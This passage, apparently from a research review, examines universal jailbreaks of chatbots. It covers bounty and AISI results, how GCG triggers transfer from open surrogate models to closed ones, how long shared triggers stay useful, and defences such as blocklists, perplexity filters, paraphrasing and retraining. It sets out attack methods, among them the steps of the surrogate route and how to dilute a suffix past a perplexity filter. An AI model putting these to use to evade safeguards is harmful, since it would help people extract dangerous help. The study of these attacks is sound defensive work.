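Later bounties did test classifiers with low refusal rates, and people broke some of them. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants for a strategy that would get a model to answer eight questions about weapons of the same four kinds. Against a system with separate input and output classifiers, participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Participants reported that these jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find.

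Some attacks got past the separate classifiers because the prompt and the reply each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation, so they next had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier.

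The final system, published in January 2026, screens with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes internally while writing, and turns the sum into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides those cases from a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

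Cunningham and colleagues had to change the earlier loss to train the probe. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless sentence, but only one then gives dangerous instructions. The earlier loss pushes the prediction towards 50% throughout the shared sentence, because half the examples that begin this way are labelled "harmful". The new loss gives more weight to the tokens at which the probe predicts harm most strongly. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the dangerous part begins, but it still receives a large penalty for a false alarm.

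The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with half as much detail as the unguarded model.

| System | Computation, relative to the separate classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious flaws found | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | Four |
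| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | None with an unguarded model's detail in the bounty, but experts outside it found some |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | None in about 1,736 hours |

The final system saves a lot of computation, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to break is thin, because it rests on the discovery of a single flaw. If the system had the same rate of flaws as the exchange classifier, we would expect 1.75 in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no more than one would be nearly even. At the rate of the separate classifiers, that chance would still be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may try hundreds of variations on an idea. The bounties also used different questions and rewards,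 and the systems guarded different Claude models.

The experts who broke the two-stage system needed substantial effort and automated tools, so if nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a bounty program, that doesn't prove a better-equipped attacker would also fail.

### What testers have found on newer models

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. It adds that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

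Models are much better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. He also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and he credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. A user whose forbidden question falls outside the most heavily guarded areas may therefore need very little effort to get an answer.

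Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour become a poorer measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find once software can do much of the search. In May, AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That shows the safeguards failed for some requests, but a few tips aren't enough to establish that a jailbreak is universal.

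In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the researchers' jailbreak was narrow. It said that the US government, AISI, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it thought someone would probably find one eventually.

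Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) repeated at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also argued that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, since much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is relevant to any jailbreak, because an attacker gains little from a bypass if an easier tool gives the same answer.

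The dispute led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale adds scores for how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. Anthropic scores breadth separately partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. The draft also lowers the capability score if a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work. A new HackerOne programme invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

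Fable 5's safeguards also blocked harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses. A developer can make universal jailbreaks harder to find by blocking more, as the prototype did in 2025, but this also blocks ordinary questions from biologists.

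### How much would a novice gain?

The case for guarding against universal jailbreaks assumes that a novice with full access to a capable model could do something dangerous that they couldn't do otherwise. The classifier studies measure how much information people extract compared with what the unguarded model writes, but they don't test this assumption. Under Sharma and colleagues' assumptions, a novice whose model answers everything would still fail at a 20-step process almost two times out of three.

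There is good evidence that models have the knowledge. AISI reports that they first matched its expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Some can write experimental protocols that have proved feasible in a laboratory, and the best are up to 90% better than human experts at suggesting fixes for failed experiments. This troubleshooting ability matters most for the threat model, because a novice who can describe a failure and get good advice doesn't need every earlier answer to be right. But these results concern the quality of the advice, and a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill to act on it.

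In its own 2026 assessment, Anthropic is more worried about other users. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model does not reach the threshold for novel ones, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

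Such a group may be able to hire people who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, or look for a new jailbreak when one fails. It may also have only a few questions that its own specialists can't answer. A universal jailbreak would save the group time, but a few narrow ones might be enough, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring about this group than about a novice.

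## Does a trigger built on one model work on another?

Most searches for a universal trigger need the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the systems an attacker would most like to control run on closed models like these. An optimised trigger threatens such a system only if the attacker can build it on an open model and it still works on the closed one.

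### The surrogate route

Wallace and colleagues described the route in 2019. The attacker trains their own model on similar data, builds the trigger on that surrogate, and then uses it against a model they can't inspect. Someone attacking a chatbot would usually download a surrogate instead of training one. Each step can fail:

1. The attacker picks one or more surrogates that resemble the target. They have to guess at the resemblance, because the developer may not disclose how it trained the target.
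2. They search for a trigger on the surrogates. The search may find nothing, especially if the surrogates are themselves hard to attack.
3. They keep the trigger with the lowest loss. A low loss may come from a quirk that only the surrogates have.
4. They send the text to the target. The target may split the same characters into different tokens, and the application may add a system prompt and filters that the attacker has never seen.
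5. They read the reply and try another trigger if the first one failed. An outsider who plants text in a web page often can't do this.

Using several surrogates should help with the third step, since a string that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to lower the loss on all of them. However, GCG adds up the models' gradients for each possible token, so the models need the same vocabulary, and Meade and colleagues therefore could not combine Llama 2 with Google's Gemma models in one search.

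The fifth step makes a large difference. If each trigger has a chance $q$ of working on the target, and the triggers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of $k$ triggers works is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each trigger has a $q=10\%$ chance of working, a chatbot user who tries 20 triggers has an 88% chance of finding one that works, while an outsider who plants one trigger and never sees the reply has a 10% chance. The user's chance is lower than 88% if the triggers tend to fail for the same reason, such as a filter that blocks all gibberish.

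### Early evidence from small models

The first transfer results were encouraging for attackers. Wallace and colleagues found that their GPT-2 trigger also worked on a larger version of GPT-2. They also tested transfer on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, by searching for trigger words on two models at once and holding out a third, which had the same architecture as one of the others but used a different kind of word embedding.

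On entailment pairs, each of the five best trigger words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less. The average drop was 90 percentage points, slightly more than on the two models used in the search. On neutral pairs, the third model's accuracy fell by 64 points, about as much as one of those two models but less than the other, which fell by 81.

Shared training data probably explains most of this transfer. All three models were trained on SNLI, so each could learn to rely on the same telltale words, such as "nobody", regardless of its embeddings. An attacker who knows the target's training data can therefore expect good transfer of this kind, but chatbot developers rarely publish that data.

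Transfer varied much more in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues built triggers on a simple model, BiDAF, and tried them on three models that were more advanced and differed in architecture, embeddings or how they split text. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the answer the attacker had planted, for two types of question.

| Trigger | BiDAF (source) | QANet | ELMo model | Character model |
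|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" questions | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| "Who" questions, search on one model | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| "Who" questions, search on an ensemble | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |

The ELMo model was the easiest of the four to attack with the "why" trigger and the hardest with the "who" triggers, so we can't predict much about how one trigger will do on a target from how another did. The last two rows show the effect of searching on several models. The ensemble trigger was 14 points weaker on the source model but stronger on the other three, and its success rate on the character model was more than twice as high. An attacker with no access to the target should prefer the ensemble trigger, even though it looks worse when tested on the source model.

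Song and colleagues tested their natural-sounding triggers on film-review classifiers. They built triggers on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and tried them on BERT, a larger pre-trained model. BERT's accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews, to about 79%, and by 51 points on negative ones, to about 40%. Triggers built on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 points on negative ones.

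Another experiment used the same architecture but changed the training data from one collection of film reviews to another. Transferred triggers lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. So a trigger can transfer between classifiers trained on different examples, at least when both judge film reviews. But none of these early classifiers were trained to resist manipulation, whereas developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

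### The claim about chatbots

In 2023 Zou and colleagues built adversarial suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots. They reported that the suffixes also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they could not inspect. These results led many people to believe that such triggers work on almost any model. If that were true, an attacker could use a fairly small amount of computing on open models to attack most commercial chatbots.

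Meade and colleagues tested this belief on 13 open models. They used the three combinations of surrogates that had done best in 2023: the smaller Vicuna alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each combination, they ran GCG three times, producing an independent 20-token trigger each time. Each search used 25 harmful requests and ran for up to 24 hours.

They then sent the same 25 requests, with the triggers added, to the other models. Because the requests were not new, this test is easier for the attacker than a real attack, and any failure comes from the change of model.

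Zou and colleagues had counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. This team instead used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the replies. They also subtracted the harmful replies that a model gives anyway:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big)$$

Subtracting the success rate without a trigger matters for weakly protected models. Koala, one of the 13, gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests in one test with no trigger. If a trigger raised that to 40%, the plain success rate would overstate the trigger's effect, which would be only 8 points. Counting negative differences as zero slightly favours the attacker, because a trigger that makes a model refuse more often is treated as having no effect.

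Transfer was inconsistent. The triggers built on Vicuna alone had some effect on the smaller Guanaco, and two of the three combinations had some effect on a chatbot called MPT. The triggers mostly failed on OpenChat. Transfer was weakest on the six models with preference training (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling), in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. For three of these models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one of the Starlings), the average rise in the rate of harmful replies was zero. Since the measure can't go below zero, none of the triggers raised the rate for those three.

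### Harder surrogates did not help

Vicuna and Guanaco may be poor stand-ins for models with preference training, so Meade and colleagues also built triggers on the six preference-trained models, using each model alone and then three pairs, each from one model family. None of these produced triggers that transferred consistently. Triggers built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, even though the same company trained both.

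Often the search had already failed on the surrogate. The three triggers built on the larger Llama 2 raised that model's rate of harmful replies by 4 points on average. Two of them got no harmful replies, so the third must have raised the rate by 12 points, which is three of the 25 requests. A search on both sizes of Llama 2 together produced three triggers, two of which got no harmful replies from either model.

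An attacker could also try to build a better surrogate by training an open model on the target's answers. Meade and colleagues did something close to this for another purpose. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on conversations with answers from the finished Llama-2-7B chatbot. Without a trigger, the copy was almost as safe as the original, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average across five collections, compared with none for the original.

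A copy of Llama-2-7B, trained from the same starting weights on the original's own answers, learned to refuse but was much easier to attack. GCG got past its refusals within the first few steps, whereas attacking the original was slow and difficult. Three triggers built on the copy were among 63, from 21 sources, that were tested on other models. Even triggers from the best source had almost no effect on the original, although the copy was a closer surrogate than an attacker could expect to have for a closed model. This was only one copy and three triggers, so a more careful imitation might work better.

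Other models trained for safety only on example answers were similarly weak. They refused most harmful requests in ordinary tests, but triggers built on them worked quickly, and triggers built on other models transferred to them more often. One model, trained on an instruction collection with 2,000 added safety examples, gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of requests without a trigger, yet it was among the easiest models to attack with transferred triggers. A developer who tests a chatbot only with plain harmful requests would miss this weakness.

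### Some triggers transfer, but the method is unreliable

The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiments and got similar figures on most of the same models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, using the original list of refusal phrases, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that triggers that transfer to preference-trained models may exist.

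"Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal" disputes the belief that an attacker can count on transfer. It calls GCG unreliable because most runs failed to produce a good trigger, and transfer inconsistent because triggers from any one source model failed on most of the other models. Zou and colleagues had shown that some suffixes work on some models they were not built on. But an attacker needs to know how likely the next suffix is to work on a particular model, and on the paper's evidence, it is unlikely to work on a model with preference training.

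GPT-3.5 is an exception, since OpenAI also used preference training on it. One possible reason is that Vicuna's developers trained it to imitate a larger model's answers, which may make Vicuna a closer match for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2. The failure of the Llama 2 copy counts against this explanation, and the experiments don't show whether it is correct.

The results also depend on one search method, GCG, and some searches had not finished after 24 hours. A better search might find triggers that transfer more widely. Meade and colleagues argue that an average attacker would have less computing power than they did, which is a fair point about amateurs but not well-funded groups.

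Inconsistent transfer is an even bigger problem for an outsider than for a chatbot user. An outsider who plants a trigger in a web page may not know which model will read it, so the trigger has to work on several possible targets. A user knows which chatbot they are talking to and needs the trigger to work only on that one.

### New requests are a different test

Meade and colleagues also tried triggers on new requests to the model they were built on, and found that they carried over much better to new requests than to other models. Triggers built on four models that had learned safety only from examples raised the rate of harmful replies even more on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. They worked almost as well on requests for hate speech and for arguments on controversial topics, although the search had included no such requests.

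The effect was weaker on a fifth collection, drawn from a dataset of conversations about harmful topics. At least one of its questions, which asks what country the Dutch live in, is harmless. The answer can't provide useful help with a crime, with or without a trigger, so questions like this would lower the measured effect. The requests in all the collections were of similar length, and a 20-token suffix may have less influence on longer requests.

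An attacker who finds that a suffix works on a hundred new requests to Vicuna has good evidence that it will work on other requests to that model, but very little evidence that it will work on GPT-4.

### How the measure changes the result

Checking for refusal phrases can overstate success. In one example from Meade and colleagues, the attacked model is asked how to steal from a shop and offers a guide to avoiding theft. The printed part of the answer contains no refusal phrase, so the 2023 rule would count it as a successful attack. The rule can also understate success, because its list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". A harmful answer that mentions that the plan is illegal would count as a refusal.

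Llama-Guard avoids these mistakes, but it checks whether a reply is harmful, not whether it is correct or useful. The evaluation also cut replies off at 64 tokens, so a model that started to comply and then refused after that point would have looked the same as one that answered in full.

Researchers also choose whether to report the best trigger's result or the average. Meade and colleagues repeated a 2023 test in which the trigger attacks the model it was built on, and they judged success by the 2023 list of phrases. The table shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

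| Model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Repeat, best of three | Repeat, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, requests used in the search | 100% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, requests used in the search | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, new requests | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

On Llama 2, the method originally succeeded on 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues ran it again and got 60% with the best of three triggers and 38% on average. They attribute the difference from the original figures to the random choice of requests. The best-of-three figure applies to an attacker who can try each trigger on the target. An attacker who has to choose one trigger beforehand should expect the average, minus any loss from changing models.

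A missing baseline can make transfer look stronger than it is. Biswas and colleagues built one set of suffixes on Llama-2-7B and another on Vicuna-7B, then tested each set on five other models. They used the same four collections of requests and two judges as in their other tests. They report the following success rates.

| Target | Suffixes built on the target for individual requests | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Vicuna |
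|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | – | 16.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 23.0% | – |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 21.0% | 20.0% |

Biswas and colleagues don't report how often the targets gave harmful answers without a suffix, so we can't tell how much of this apparently strong transfer is due to the suffixes. On one of the four collections, *MaliciousInstruct*, the suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 12 of 50 requests to Vicuna, or 24%. Meade and colleagues found that the same version of Vicuna gave harmful replies to 35% of that collection with no suffix. The two studies used different judges, so one can't simply subtract the figures, but the 24% is no evidence that the suffixes had any effect.

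The choice of surrogate also made little difference. On all four targets that received suffixes from both sources, the two success rates differed by at most 4 percentage points, while rates across targets ranged from 20% to 49%. We would expect this if success depended mostly on how willing the target already was to answer.

The 16.5% on Llama 2 is harder to explain by the model's willingness to answer harmful requests without a trigger. In tests by Meade and colleagues, Llama-2-7B gave no harmful replies without a trigger, and triggers from Vicuna did not change that. They ran Llama 2 with a system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful content, and they used a different search, a different judge and fewer requests. Any of these differences could account for the disagreement. On one collection, suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded on 13 of 50 requests to Llama 2, while suffixes built on Llama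 2 itself succeeded on 12. Since the transferred suffixes did as well as the direct attack, it would be useful to know how random strings perform.

### What predicts transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looks for measurable properties that predict successful transfer. The study used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four small or medium-sized open models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 questions, for 990,000 attempts per model.

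To find the refusal direction mentioned earlier, $v$, they take the model's average internal state after harmful requests and subtract its average state after harmless ones. Let $a$ be the state after a particular request and $a_s$ the state after the same request with a suffix. They measure three things:

- how strongly the request points towards refusal, $a\cdot v$;
- the suffix's push away from refusal, $a\cdot v - a_s\cdot v$;
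- the sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the state at right angles to $v$.

Suppose the state has only two entries, with $v=(1,0)$, $a=(3,1)$ and $a_s=(1,2)$. The request's refusal score is 3 and the suffix lowers it to 1, so the push is 2. The second entry changes from 1 to 2, so the sideways shift is 1.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how each property changes the odds of success. The table shows the factor by which the odds change when one property rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their average.

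| Model | Request points towards refusal | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.008 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, tested on Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.28 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the odds by 21 would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%. The push usually has a large effect, while the sideways shift helps on some models and hurts on others. Similarity in meaning between the new question and the one the suffix was built for explained at most about 5% of the variation.

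Only the last row concerns transfer between models, and it covers 9,900 attempts from one small model, Llama, to another, Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that none of the three properties had a significant effect. Suffixes transferred more often from the better-protected Llama to the less protected Qwen than in the other direction. This difference fits the 2024 experiments, in which the target's training mattered a great deal.

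The findings are more useful for explaining transfer than for carrying out an attack. Calculating how far a trigger pushes a model along its refusal direction requires the model's internal states, which the developer of a closed model doesn't reveal. An attacker can do this calculation only on a surrogate model, where different strings may have the same effect.

The researchers tried to use the push to build better suffixes. They changed GCG's objective on Llama-3.2-1B to reward a larger push, then tested the suffixes on the same model with 20 questions. Success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1% when the reward was too large. Rewarding the sideways shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Both gains were from a very low base, and neither test involved a second model.

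### Newer closed models

Reported attacks on newer commercial models have been less successful than those in the 2023 results. Biswas and colleagues report only limited success with their suffixes on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, and give no figures. They suggest that newer safety training or architectures may make the models more resistant. In the 2026 prompt-injection tests described earlier, suffixes built on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on two GPT-5 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests used one small surrogate, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker who searches on several large ones.

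It is also hard to tell why a trigger fails on a closed service. The model may resist it, a filter may remove it, the system prompt may interfere with it, or the company may have blocked that kind of string. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they could not rule out these explanations. The cause matters less to the attacker, who only sees that the trigger failed, than to anyone who wants to know whether the model would be safe without its filters.

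## How long does a shared trigger stay useful?

A trigger may stop working once the company running the chatbot recognises the string. Reusing a trigger saves the attacker work, but every use leaves another copy in the company's logs. An attacker who writes a new text for each input avoids this problem, because blocking one text does little to stop the next.

Gilmer and colleagues note that moving second lets the defender collect what the attacker has already produced and train a new model on it. This works if the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, because the method then keeps producing the same kind of input. A shared string is the easiest case because every sample is identical. A GCG search is harder to defend against because it computes the string from a particular model's weights, so running it again on the new model produces a new string.

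Reuse also gives attackers a reason to be stealthy, because a person or program checking the logs is more likely to notice a gibberish string sent a thousand times than one sent once.

A simple model shows how exposure limits a trigger's use. Suppose each use has a chance $r$ of alerting the company to the string, people use it $u$ times a day, and the company takes $d$ days to block it after noticing it. The expected number of uses is about

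$$\frac{1}{r}+u\,d$$

As an invented example, let $r$ be 1 in 1,000 and $d$ be 14 days. One person who uses the string 10 times a day gets about 1,140 uses over 114 days. If that person posts it on a forum and people use it 10,000 times a day, it lasts only about 14 days but gets about 141,000 uses. Someone who wants the string for personal use has reason to keep it private, while someone who wants widespread harm or publicity has reason to post it. Blocking the string in one day instead of 14 would cut the total to 11,000 uses if it were posted, but only to 1,010 if it were kept private.

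### Blocking a known string

An exact blocklist rejects any prompt that contains a known trigger. If the trigger is 20 unrelated tokens, the blocklist will almost never reject an ordinary user's prompt, because ordinary users are unlikely to type that sequence. A short, readable trigger is harder to block without rejecting legitimate text. "Irredeemably disgusting garbage", one of the fluent triggers described earlier, could easily appear in an honest film review.

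Changing one character defeats an exact blocklist, but it may also break the trigger. The *FlipJev* suffixes lost nearly all their effect when altered. Readable triggers can be fragile too. Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) translated triggers they had built against Google's Gemini 2.0 into four other languages. Translation weakened 74% of them, especially those that had worked best in English, but strengthened some of the weaker ones.

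A fuzzy blocklist looks for patterns instead of exact text. In an early test, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example. For the fuzzy blocklist, a model then wrote search patterns that matched the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts. The patterns cut the success of new attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold. They did noticeably worse on variants, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher.

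Retraining a separate model that screens prompts worked better, reducing attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on variants. Every defence made the system refuse more harmless prompts, but the retrained screening model added very few refusals. These strategies produce a different text each time, so a single fixed string should be easier to stop. But the test assumes that the company has already noticed a successful attack.

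### Filtering text that looks strange

A perplexity filter can catch a string that nobody has reported. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, as might happen with gibberish, it is 10,000. The filter flags any text above a chosen threshold.

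Ordinary text can hide a strange suffix from a perplexity filter by lowering the prompt's overall perplexity. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 follows ordinary text with a perplexity of 20. With 20 tokens of ordinary text, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 447. With 180 tokens, it is about 37, and a filter with a threshold of 100 would miss the suffix. A windowed filter measures short stretches separately, so the surrounding text affects the result much less.

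In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes for five chatbots. The windowed filter caught every suffix, and the plain one missed 1% of those for one model and none for the others. But the windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 15% to 16% on two of the models. The researchers considered rejecting so many prompts untenable, and suggested that a filter could instead select prompts for further checks.

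Shi and colleagues got fewer false alarms in 2025 when they tested the filter on emails that an assistant had fetched. Some of the emails contained triggers built against Gemini 1.5 or a smaller Google model. The filter caught 68% to 90% of triggers made of random tokens and flagged at most 1% of harmless emails. It did poorly on readable triggers. With the false-alarm rate set to 1% on Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

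A perplexity filter needs little extra computation, because a model already calculates token probabilities as it runs. Its main drawback is that it can wrongly block users whose text contains code, web addresses or mathematics, all of which can have high perplexity.

Fluent triggers avoid perplexity filters by looking like ordinary text. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), readable suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG suffixes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of jailbreak attempts that rely on fluent, meaningful wording. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts (11.5%) succeeded. However, once a company knows a fluent trigger, it can blocklist the string as easily as it could gibberish.

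### Changing the input

Many optimised triggers are fragile, so a defender can try to break them before the model reads them. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If a trigger works on 20% of the altered copies, it has about a 6% chance of working on at least three out of five. If it works on 60% of copies, that chance is 68%, so the defence helps only against fragile triggers. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that SmoothLLM cuts the success of GCG attacks to below 1%. Using five copies means running the model five times, and the random changes can also damage an ordinary user's request.

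Another method splits words into unusual tokens, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". In the 2023 tests, random splitting lowered the success of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Refusal training may work less well on text split in unfamiliar ways. Splitting also lowered Vicuna's win rate in a test of answer quality from 54% to 48%.

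Having another model paraphrase the prompt did more to stop the suffixes. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, the same as with no suffix, and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the 31% with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco.

Shi and colleagues found paraphrasing only marginally successful as a defense on Gemini 2.0. Two of their three main attack methods produced readable triggers, and a paraphrase can preserve a readable instruction. They saw no loss of quality in email summaries, but warn that paraphrasing could harm responses to complicated requests. Users also wait longer, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

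### Retraining on old attacks

Researchers in 2023 also tried adding handwritten attack prompts to a model's training data. This had almost no effect on GCG suffixes, which still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Training on the suffixes themselves would have required far more computation, because each one takes a long time to find.

Google did train on automatically generated triggers when it developed Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues describe three steps:

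1. They wrote a wide range of conversations in which an assistant uses tools and handles private information.
2. They inserted thousands of triggers that made the model try to leak that information.
3. They paired each successful attack with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected instruction, then trained the model on these pairs.

Shi and colleagues then tested 1,799 prompts containing triggers built against Gemini 2.0. The triggers succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The tools in this test did not appear in the new training data, so the model had not just memorised how to respond for each tool. Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability in the retrained model, and its score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models.

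Retraining may not explain the whole drop, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from its predecessor in other ways and triggers often fail on a new model. The old triggers still worked about a fifth as often as before, so some can outlast the model they were built on. Attackers who adapt to a defence often do better than those who reuse old triggers, so a low success rate for old triggers does not show that a model is safe.

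Replacing a blocked trigger can be cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly successful one against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a trigger succeeds 40% of the time and each success is worth $5, as in the earlier invented example, five uses recover $10 on average. Blocking the string after hundreds of uses would do little to discourage the attacker, although the next search may cost more if the model is defended.

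A company can update a separate detector much more often than a large chatbot. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 3,900 handwritten universal jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels reduced the share it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts, which would be 1,000 a day for a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily.

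Repetition probably explains much of these results. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts on a website where people shared them, so each text appeared about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also used the votes each text received to simulate how often people used it, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Self-training might fail if attackers suddenly changed their method, because the detector would train on its own wrong labels.

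For such cases they built a second detector that uses universality as a warning sign. If a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests in its place, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a small model. If the replies cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

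This detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, so it was less accurate overall than the retrained one. But it was better at finding attacks unlike those in the training data, including GCG suffixes. An attack that works for only one request would pass the check. A universal trigger could also pass if it works on the company's chatbot but not on the small model that runs the check.

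### How quickly companies respond

A company that hosts a model can add a filter for all its users at once. The few public reports suggest that this can take anywhere from a day to two weeks. OpenAI says it took one business day to fix an attack on ChatGPT Agent reported by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attack, which succeeded about half the time, combined a hijacking of the agent with ordinary software flaws, so the repair time is a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI could stop a trigger.

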